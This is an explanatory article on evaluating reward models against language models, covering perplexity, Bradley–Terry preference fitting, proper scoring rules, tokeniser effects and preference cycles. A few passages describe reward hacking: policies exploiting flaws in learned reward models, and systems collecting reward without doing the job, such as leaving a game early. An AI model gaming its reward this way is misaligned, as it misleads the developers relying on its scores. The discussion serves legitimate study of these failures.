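# Why evaluating reward models is harder than evaluating language models by held-out perplexity

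## What language models and reward models are trained to predict

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give an answer a numerical score. Developers usually use the two together, as they did for ChatGPT. They first train the language model on a large amount of text, and later use the reward model's scores to train it further, so that its answers come closer to the ones people prefer.

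The standard tests for language models and reward models both use data held out from training. The usual measure for a language model is perplexity, which reflects how much probability the model gives to unseen text. For a reward model, it is pairwise accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Good pairwise accuracy guarantees much less about how a model will perform in use than good perplexity does.

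### Next-token prediction and perplexity

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, and a rare word is often several. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens.

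Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce prediction with an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which is "so beautifully ...". The next word could well be "blue", "green" or "clear", and is unlikely to be "refrigerator". A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually came next in the text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains that token.

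Training reduces the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on all the tokens before it, so the token losses add up to minus the logarithm of the text's probability.

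Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. The model did as well as someone predicting the rolls of a fair four-sided die. (Most software uses natural logarithms and powers of *e*, which give the same result.) Lower perplexity is better, and the lowest possible value is 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over DeepSeek's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000 on any text.

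A large enough model could reach a low perplexity on its training text by memorizing it. Researchers therefore compute perplexity on held-out data, which are documents kept out of training and used only for testing. The lowest perplexity a model can reach also depends on the documents, because part of the average loss comes from the unpredictability of the language itself and only the rest from the model's error.

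### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A model can be excellent at predicting the next token and still be a poor assistant. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook, shows two models continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only next-token training, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and other stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, which went through further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The first continuation is a reasonable guess at what a web page might contain, but it isn't what a person with a question wants.

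One remedy, which developers use as a first step, is to train the model to imitate good answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that such answers are expensive to collect, and that for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is rarely a single correct response for a model to copy. Most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

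Each such choice yields a preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking one response as preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. In the example, a user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was correct as of its last update, and recommends checking a current source. The label marks GPT-4's answer as preferred. Zuma left office in 2018, so GPT-4's answer may have been preferred because it was correct, but it was also longer and more careful, and the label does not show which of these reasons mattered.

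Some projects collect rankings and split them into pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Other projects ask labellers how strongly they prefer one response over another. According to the RLHF Book, most developers keep only which response was preferred. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had diminished.

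To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden positive strength *p*, and that the first response wins with probability *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂). If one writes each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, and divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the first strength, the formula becomes

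P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given prompt x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of 1/2 of winning. A response that leads by 1 wins with probability 0.73, and one that leads by 3 wins with probability 0.95.

The reward model itself usually starts life as a language model. Developers remove the final layer, which produced the token probabilities, and put in its place a small layer with a single output. The network still turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in the case of LLaMA 7B), but now the last step is a weighted sum of that list, and the result is the score. For each preference pair, training computes the score of both responses and then the loss

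−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that it involves no claim that human values really are a single number or really follow a logistic curve.

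The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score has no meaning on its own. A response that scores 3 is good if the alternatives score 1 and bad if they score 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a score as the probability that an answer is correct.

Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher than the other. Random guessing gives 50%. The metric ignores the size of the difference between the two scores.

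### How developers use the scores

The language model that a reward model steers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The simpler way to steer the policy is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy produces N responses to the same prompt (say, sixteen), the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring response. The policy's parameters don't change.

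Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the policy itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. Until then, a designer normally had to write the reward function by hand. A slightly wrong function could produce a system that collected reward without doing the job, for example by leaving a game early to avoid losing points. Learning the reward from people's judgements was meant to avoid this problem.

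The standard recipe for language models follows InstructGPT. Developers first train a language model on written demonstrations, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then sample responses from such models, have people compare the responses, and fit a reward model to the comparisons. In the last stage, the language model being trained, called the policy, answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times, with new answers from the updated policy.

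The aim of the last stage is to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and the constant τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers include this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, so training the policy too hard against it can lead to higher scores but worse answers, a failure called over-optimisation.

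In both uses, the reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, rather than the pairs in its training data. In RLHF, those answers come from a policy that the reward model's earlier scores helped to shape.

### Learned rewards in 2026

Reward models of this kind are now used alongside two other sources of reward. One is an automatic check, in which a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against a set of tests. Such a check returns the same verdict every time and takes very little compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the training that follows next-token prediction, advises making tasks checkable whenever possible, partly because a learned reward is an approximation with flaws that the policy can find. The book acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. Liu and colleagues add that even where a check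 exists, it tends to capture a narrow idea of quality.

The other is the language model as judge, also known as a generative reward model, which reads grading instructions and writes out a verdict. For its V4 models, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output only a score. Rule-based checks cover the tasks that are easy to verify, and the policy itself judges the rest, with reinforcement learning improving both its judging and its answers. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes a combination of rules, learned scoring models and judges. Its developers found that rules were precise but limited in the tasks they could cover. Learned scoring models gave steady signals and trained efficiently, but the policy could more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Judges were harder to exploit in this way, but their grades were noisier.

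So conventional reward models are no longer the only option, but they remain in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, from October 2026, still treats the Bradley–Terry formulation as the dominant way to build one, and Lambert's textbook reports that judges tend to trail dedicated reward models on the benchmarks for this task. Judges also need to be evaluated, because someone has to find out how well a judge's preferences match people's and, as Liu and colleagues point out, how its biases carry over into any model that learns from it.

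### The perplexity of a reward model

Reward models have an equivalent of perplexity, so the lack of one is not what makes them hard to evaluate. Their Bradley–Terry loss is a negative log-likelihood, just like the loss of a language model. The only difference is that a language model predicts the next token out of perhaps 128,000, while a reward model predicts which of two responses a person will choose. Averaging the loss over held-out preference pairs and taking the exponential gives the reward model's perplexity.

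A reward model that always gives both responses the same score assigns probability 1/2 to every choice, so its perplexity is 2. Perplexity falls towards 1 as the model predicts each choice correctly with more certainty. It has no upper limit, because a confident mistake can raise it by any amount. If people split nine to one on a certain kind of pair, even a model that assigns exactly 0.9 to the majority choice will have a perplexity of 1.38 on those pairs.

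A reward model's perplexity can change while its pairwise accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gives the preferred response probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in three held-out pairs. It ranks two of the three correctly, so its accuracy is 67%. Its average loss is 0.415 and its perplexity is 1.51, which is better than the 2 that coin-flipping would give. Multiplying all the model's scores by five leaves the rankings and accuracy unchanged but pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The loss on the misranked pair then grows enough to raise the perplexity to 2.05, slightly worse than coin-flipping.

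Whether accuracy or perplexity matters more depends on how the reward model is used. Multiplying the scores by five doesn't change which response best-of-N sampling picks, because that depends only on the order of the scores. It does change the result of RLHF with the penalty described above, because it has the same effect as making the penalty one fifth as strong. Perplexity reflects this change in scale and accuracy misses it, though both are averages over the same held-out pairs.

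According to Kaufmann and colleagues, one advantage of a separate reward model is that developers can evaluate it in isolation, before any policy has trained on its scores. Held-out perplexity allows this and takes little compute, but it is harder to draw conclusions from than a language model's perplexity. A held-out perplexity of 4 describes how well a language model predicts text, which is the task it was trained for. For a reward model, a held-out perplexity of 1.5 describes how well it predicts a particular collection of human choices, but the developer wants to know whether a policy trained to maximize its scores will give better answers.

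## Why held-out perplexity works, and where it fails

Researchers came to trust perplexity partly because it predicted speech recognition errors. A speech recogniser needs a language model to choose between word sequences that sound alike, and researchers long used the model's perplexity as a stand-in for the word error rate, the share of words the recogniser would get wrong. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found a nearly linear relation between the logarithms of the two measures. The paper re-examines that relation because newer recognisers already contain some language modelling.

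Other reasons to trust perplexity don't depend on this record. Held-out text contains the correct answers, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The test text also comes from the source the model learned to predict, and the model doesn't affect which texts appear.

### An answer key without a judge

Fresh test data for perplexity is easy to collect because text needs no labels. For *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) wanted text that none of their models could have seen in training. They collected 3,366 documents from Wikipedia, 6,001 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 44,384 from the research repository arXiv, keeping only material from 2025 because all their models were older. Collecting 50,000 new preference pairs would have required 50,000 human judgements.

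The answer key is only a record of what someone wrote, however. A document full of mistakes serves as well as an accurate one.

### Why only the true probabilities minimise the loss

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The logarithmic loss used to compute perplexity is strictly proper.

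Take the sentence about Walden Pond again, and suppose that in text of this kind the next word is "blue" 70% of the time and "green" 30% of the time. A model gives "blue" a probability of *q* and "green" the rest. Its average loss is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which comes to the following values in bits:

| Probability given to "blue" | Average loss | Excess over the minimum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
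| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.912 | 0.031 | 1.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0 | 1.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.922 | 0.041 | 1.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 | 0.222 | 2.15 |

With natural logarithms, the slope of the loss is (*q* − 0.7) / (*q*(1 − *q*)). The slope is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so the loss has its only minimum at *q* = 0.7. A model that gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 correctly ranks it as the more likely word, but its loss is higher than that of a model that gives each word 0.5.

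Other plausible scores lack this property. If the score were the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, its average would be 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. A developer who maximized this score would pick a model that was certain of "blue". Accuracy also fails, because it is the same for every *q* above 0.5.

The general result takes one line of algebra. Write *p*(*x*) for the true probability of each possible next token and *q*(*x*) for the model's. Adding and subtracting log *p*(*x*) inside the average loss gives

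−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

The left side is the cross-entropy, the expected loss on new text. The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, the same measure that appears in the RLHF penalty. It is never negative, because ln *z* is at most *z* − 1 for any positive *z*, with equality only at *z* = 1. Setting *z* = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) and averaging over the true probabilities shows that minus the divergence is at most Σ *q*(*x*) − Σ *p*(*x*), which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when *q* = *p* everywhere.

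The argument applies to whole texts as well as single tokens. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a model that assigns the correct probability to each token, given the tokens before it, also assigns the correct probability to the whole sequence.

This makes perplexity a good way to rank models. Two models tested on the same text face the same entropy, so it cancels out of the difference between their losses. If one model's loss is 0.1 bits per token lower, its estimated divergence from the data is also 0.1 bits per token lower. Chen, Huang and colleagues note in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) that nobody can compute the divergence itself in general, because that would require the true probabilities of the text. A loss of 2 bits per token could be almost all entropy, or mostly the model's error.

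Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, prove a version of the split that uses only the word frequencies in the test text itself. It works well when the model looks back one or two words, because each such context occurs many times with different continuations. With long contexts, almost every one occurs once, so the measured entropy shrinks to nearly nothing and the split no longer separates difficult text from a poor model. (The loss of a reward model divides in the same way, with people's choices in place of tokens.)

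### Text the model did not choose

Researchers usually choose held-out documents at random from the same collection as the training text. People wrote these documents without reference to the model, so its errors don't affect which texts it is tested on. Developers also don't normally train a second model to produce text that has high probability under the first. But once a policy is being trained to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, the reward model's errors affect which responses it has to score.

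A perplexity result holds only for text like the test text, and changing that text can change how models compare. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting each model's results on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, against its perplexity. When perplexity was measured on held-out C4 text, the two groups fell on the same curve. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to do much better at the same perplexity. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching between these validation texts reversed which training collection looked better.

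In a small experiment at Google DeepMind, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) tested how well perplexity tracks accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. For *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, they trained a model on strings of up to 16 binary digits to tell whether each string contained an odd number of 1s. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and tested each copy. On unseen strings of the same lengths as the training strings, lower perplexity closely tracked higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

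Perplexity can favor a less accurate model because it also depends on confidence. Suppose one model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.6. Another answers 80% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. The less accurate model has a perplexity of 1.88 and the more accurate one 2.53, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A strictly proper score should penalize this overconfidence, since 0.99 is a bad estimate of an 80% chance. But someone who only needs the answers would choose the second model.

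### The effect of the tokeniser

Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, so two models that predict a text equally well can have different perplexities if their tokenisers, the programs that cut text into pieces, produce different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models both give a phrase a probability of 2⁻¹², so that each has a total loss of 12 bits. One tokeniser cuts the phrase into three tokens, which makes the average 4 bits and the perplexity 16. The other cuts it into six, which makes the average 2 bits and the perplexity 4.

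*Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes the effect as a bias against tokenisers that produce shorter sequences. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model tested on a language whose script was absent from its training data. The tokeniser splits the text into very small units, possibly single bytes. Dividing the total loss by so many tokens lowers the perplexity, even though the model has not learned the language.

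The usual remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text and is 1 for both models in the example above. This measure still depends on the tokeniser, though many papers say it doesn't. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* by applying it to models that have learned nothing. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over the vocabulary, so its loss per token is about the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary raises this loss but cuts the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, untrained models had the fewest bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Developers build most vocabularies by making common strings in real text into single tokens, so even randomly chosen tokens produce common strings more often than rare ones.

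Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no other measure can fully solve the problem. Ideally, only the true probabilities would get the best score, two models that give every text the same probability would score the same whatever their tokenisers, and all untrained models would tie. But text could follow the probabilities of an untrained model with tokeniser A, and another model with tokeniser A could copy the predictions of an untrained model with tokeniser B. Under the first two conditions, the copy must score worse than the first model, because its probabilities aren't the true ones, and the same as the model it copies, so the two untrained models can't tie.

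Bits per byte loses the tie but keeps the other two properties. It is still a sound measure of how compactly a model and its tokeniser together can encode a text. Models that share a tokeniser don't have the problem.

### A wrong answer with almost perfect perplexity

Averaging over tokens can also hide an error, even with a fixed tokeniser. Veličković and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, can get a sequence wrong while its log-perplexity on that sequence approaches zero, the best possible value. Their proof uses a task in which the model receives a string of 0s and 1s, followed by a stop sign, and has to copy the string.

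Suppose a model copies a particular string correctly at any length, giving each correct digit a probability of at least 0.9999, and one digit of that string is then flipped in the prompt. A 2025 theorem by Pasten and colleagues implies that such a model's output probabilities barely change if the altered digits are a small enough fraction of the input. If the string is long enough, one digit meets that condition, so the model still produces the original string and gets the flipped digit wrong.

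Suppose the string has 10,000 digits and the model gives the flipped one a probability of one in a million. With natural logarithms, that digit adds 13.8 to the total loss, and the other 9,999 together add about 1. The average loss is 0.0015, for a perplexity of 1.0015. As the string gets longer, the error's contribution to the average approaches zero, leaving only the model's slight uncertainty about the other digits. If the model is certain of those, the log-perplexity approaches zero too.

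The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token, stays equally confident at every length, and uses a certain type of position encoding, as most current models do. Veličković and colleagues looked for the effect in Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model, by comparing strings of zeros with strings of zeros that end in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of the final 1 collapsed while the log-perplexities of the two kinds of string converged. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to the string.

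This is consistent with the derivation above, because the total loss includes the mistake, but dividing by 10,000 makes its effect on the average negligible. Chen and colleagues describe a related gap in ordinary use, where the loss per token can be modest while the divergence over a whole response grows with the response's length. This matters for tasks such as long calculations, where one wrong token can ruin the result.

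### Perplexity and performance on tasks

Few people use a language model just to predict text, so researchers compare perplexity with results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In their 2025 study, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from earlier work. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved predictably as the loss fell, following a simple curve that one could extend from small models to large ones. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied noisily or showed no trend.

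The 39% figure includes only tasks with predictable curves, so it understates how often lower loss goes with better results. For example, a task counts as a failure if models stay at chance and then improve sharply. The count also depends on details of the experiment. Results on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer choices.

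The curve relating perplexity to benchmark performance may be the same for many models, even if it is hard to extend. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 saved copies of models. Models trained on the same data that reached the same loss on general text also had closely matched losses on benchmark answers, even when one was a transformer and the other a Mamba model, which has a very different design. Changing the training data shifted this relation substantially. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude that models of equal perplexity have equal capabilities with the data held fixed. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which concerns the loss on correct answers. In one case, that loss followed the expected curve although the model never did better than chance on the questions.

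Models from different companies have different training data, and some have seen much more material resembling a given benchmark. Zhang and colleagues set out to remove this advantage. They took 61 models from six families, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, science, medicine and mathematics. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on that benchmark's own training questions. This took 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then compared the benchmark rankings with rankings by bits per byte on their fresh 2025 text. (They left Gemma models out of this comparison because the software measured their perplexity unreliably.)

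Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When the models were tested without further fine-tuning, the average tau between perplexity and benchmark rankings was 0.48, so the two agreed on about 74% of pairs. When every model was fine-tuned before both kinds of test, the average tau rose to 0.74, or about 87% of pairs. The tau between average perplexity and average benchmark performance rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Among base models, which have had only next-token training, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning with a tau of 0.78.

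This is good evidence that perplexity reflects a general ability to learn tasks, at least across models of very different sizes. Choosing between similar models is harder. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a single 1-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned them all. The variant with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of the 1,225 possible pairs, depending on the type of task, which is worse than chance. Some variants had learned to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token, so ordinary perplexity may have been the wrong test for them. The variant with lower perplexity on gap-filling did better in 61% to 70% of pairs.

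More training can also improve a base model but make it perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The longer training improved the base model, but after both versions were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2% worse on several benchmarks. They did not find this drop in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same numbers of tokens.

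Schaeffer and Koyejo offer a more general explanation for such mismatches. Many different solutions to a mathematics problem reach the same final number, and a benchmark usually checks only the number. Two models can reach it equally often but divide their probability differently among the possible wordings. The benchmark scores them equally. A strictly proper score on the exact text has to separate them, because at most one matches the true frequencies of the wordings. Strict propriety therefore makes the logarithmic loss trustworthy for text, but also makes it sensitive to differences that are irrelevant to the task.

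The loss is also an average, so it can hide rare failures that matter. Best-of-N sampling succeeds if at least one of N responses is good, so a model needs to give good responses enough probability to appear among N samples. In a graph-reasoning experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model's divergence from the data kept falling during training, while the share of responses to which it gave far too little probability sometimes rose. A model with lower cross-entropy could be less likely to produce a correct answer among many samples.

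### Closeness to text, truth and usefulness

If two models share a tokeniser and the test set is large enough, the model with lower held-out perplexity gives probabilities closer to the frequencies in the kind of text tested. But the most common claim in that text may be false. If 70% of the texts that discuss a question repeat a popular mistake and 30% correct it, the model with the lowest possible perplexity gives the mistake a probability of 0.7.

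A model with lower perplexity is not always more useful. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, tends to improve benchmark results but worsen perplexity on general text. Among the instruction-tuned models in Zhang and colleagues' study, perplexity before the extra fine-tuning predicted later performance with a tau of only 0.51. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak relation for 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. The rank correlation between loss on ordinary web text and benchmark performance averaged 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. A weighted loss on worked solutions to the problems gave 0.33, so more relevant text was not enough. Combining 80 statistics of the models' token probabilities on such solutions, with weights fitted to known results on other benchmarks, raised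 the correlation to 0.81.

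## What comparisons reveal about a reward function, and what they leave open

A reward model's loss, like a language model's, combines unpredictability in the data with error in the model. But the loss reflects the model's errors only on pairs of responses that people compared, and developers also use the model's scores to choose among responses that nobody compared.

Ideally, a developer would know, for every pair of responses to a prompt, the probability that a person would pick one over the other. The order of the two depends only on which is picked more than half the time. The strength of the preference is how far the probability is from one half. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of being picked divided by the probability of not being picked, are a convenient measure of strength because under the Bradley–Terry model they equal the difference between the two responses'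 scores. A response picked 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10.

Scores can also reproduce people's preferences only if the preferences for different pairs are consistent. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for these two pairs add up to 2.20, so A has to beat C 90% of the time. If people choose A over C only 60% of the time, no three scores can match all three figures.

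### The loss as an average error over compared pairs

Most statistical work on the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the data follow it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what a reward model learns whether or not this assumption holds. The analysis treats how people choose between two responses separately from the comparison distribution, which is how often each prompt and pair of responses occurs in the data, regardless of which response wins.

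Suppose the pair A and B makes up a share *w* of all comparisons, and people choose A in a fraction *p* of them. If the reward model gives A a probability *q* of winning, this pair contributes

w × [ −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) ]

to the average loss. The part in brackets is the loss from the Walden Pond example, with A and B in place of "blue" and "green". It therefore equals the entropy of people's choice plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. Summing over all pairs gives

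average loss = constant + Σ w × KL(true preference ‖ predicted preference).

The constant depends on how evenly people split, not on the reward model. Each divergence is zero only when *q* equals *p*. So if the true preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model with the lowest possible loss has the right probability for every pair in the comparison distribution. A pair outside that distribution has *w* = 0, so its term is zero however wrong the prediction is.

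### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. People prefer A to B in 75% of labels, and nobody has compared C with either. A reward model that scores A at 1.10, B at 0 and C at some number *c* predicts the 75% correctly. Its held-out loss is 0.562 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), for a perplexity of 1.75. This is the lowest loss any model can achieve on these pairs, and it doesn't depend on *c*. But A has the highest score only if *c* is below 1.10. If *c* is higher, best-of-N sampling will return C whenever the policy produces it.

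Perplexity has no such gap among the possible next tokens, because a language model's probabilities must add up to 1. If a model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5 in a context where nobody writes it, only 0.5 remains for all the words that people write there, and the average loss in that context is at least 1 bit above its minimum. A reward model's scores have no fixed total, so it can overrate C and still score A and B correctly. Both measures miss errors in contexts that are absent from the test data, but when a context is present, the probability given to any token in the vocabulary affects perplexity.

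A real reward model can't set *c* freely. One network computes all the scores, so whatever it learned from A, B and other prompts also affects its score for C. That score may be good, but held-out comparisons of A with B provide no evidence either way.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, comparing C with just one of the other responses is enough to determine its score. Suppose people choose C over B 90% of the time. Then *c* must be 2.20, and the model predicts that C beats A 75% of the time, though nobody compared them. A modest number of comparisons can therefore rank many responses. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores that fit the data are unique up to one added constant when chains of comparisons link all the responses. If the responses fall into two groups with no comparison between them, each group has its own constant, and the data can't show which group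 is better.

### When one score per response is enough

Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model is guaranteed to fit the data if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses are generated independently of each other. The right score for a response is then the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of generating it as a winner divided by the probability of generating it as a loser.

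A developer can meet this condition by having a strong model write every "preferred" response and a weak model write every "rejected" one. Suppose they produce three responses at these rates:

| Response | Strong model | Weak model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| B | 30% | 30% | ln 1 = 0 |
| C | 10% | 50% | ln 0.2 = −1.61 |

In a comparison of A and B, A wins with weight 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B wins with weight 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. So A wins 75% of the time, exactly the rate implied by the scores. The same calculation also matches the scores for the other two pairs.

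Conversely, if preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, some independent process would produce the same preferences, but the actual data may have been generated differently. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses then depend on each other.

A score can fit the comparisons perfectly without measuring quality. In the table, the score measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, including any differences in their style. Xing makes a similar point about a general preference for concise answers or familiar formats. If that preference adds a fixed amount to each response's appeal, it fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and becomes part of the score.

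### Preference cycles

Sometimes no set of scores fits the comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that this can happen with only three labellers. Suppose one ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, known in voting theory since the 18th century. No reward model can reproduce such a cycle, whatever formula connects scores to choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

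*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through a cycle with these same two-thirds majorities. Each preference has log-odds of ln 2, so the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or 2.08. Score differences around any cycle add up to zero, so no set of scores can match these preferences. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, which gives a perplexity of 2. Predicting with the true probabilities would give 1.89. The best possible reward model therefore has the same perplexity as a coin toss, even though people had a two-to-one preference on every pair.

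A poor held-out loss can thus have several causes. Dong and colleagues divide the loss above its minimum into two terms. The embedding loss occurs when the network represents different responses identically and so must give them the same score. The agreement cost occurs when the preferences among responses the network can distinguish don't fit any set of scores. A more detailed representation lowers the embedding loss but can expose more preference cycles, which raise the agreement cost. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. Limited data or imperfect fitting probably contributed, since a more detailed representation can reproduce any scores that a coarser one allows.

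Inconsistent preferences can also lead a reward model to the wrong order when the majority is right about every pair. Xing constructs a case in which A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C. Most people see this in each comparison, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others. With one choice of numbers, and equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0:

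| Comparison | People's choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

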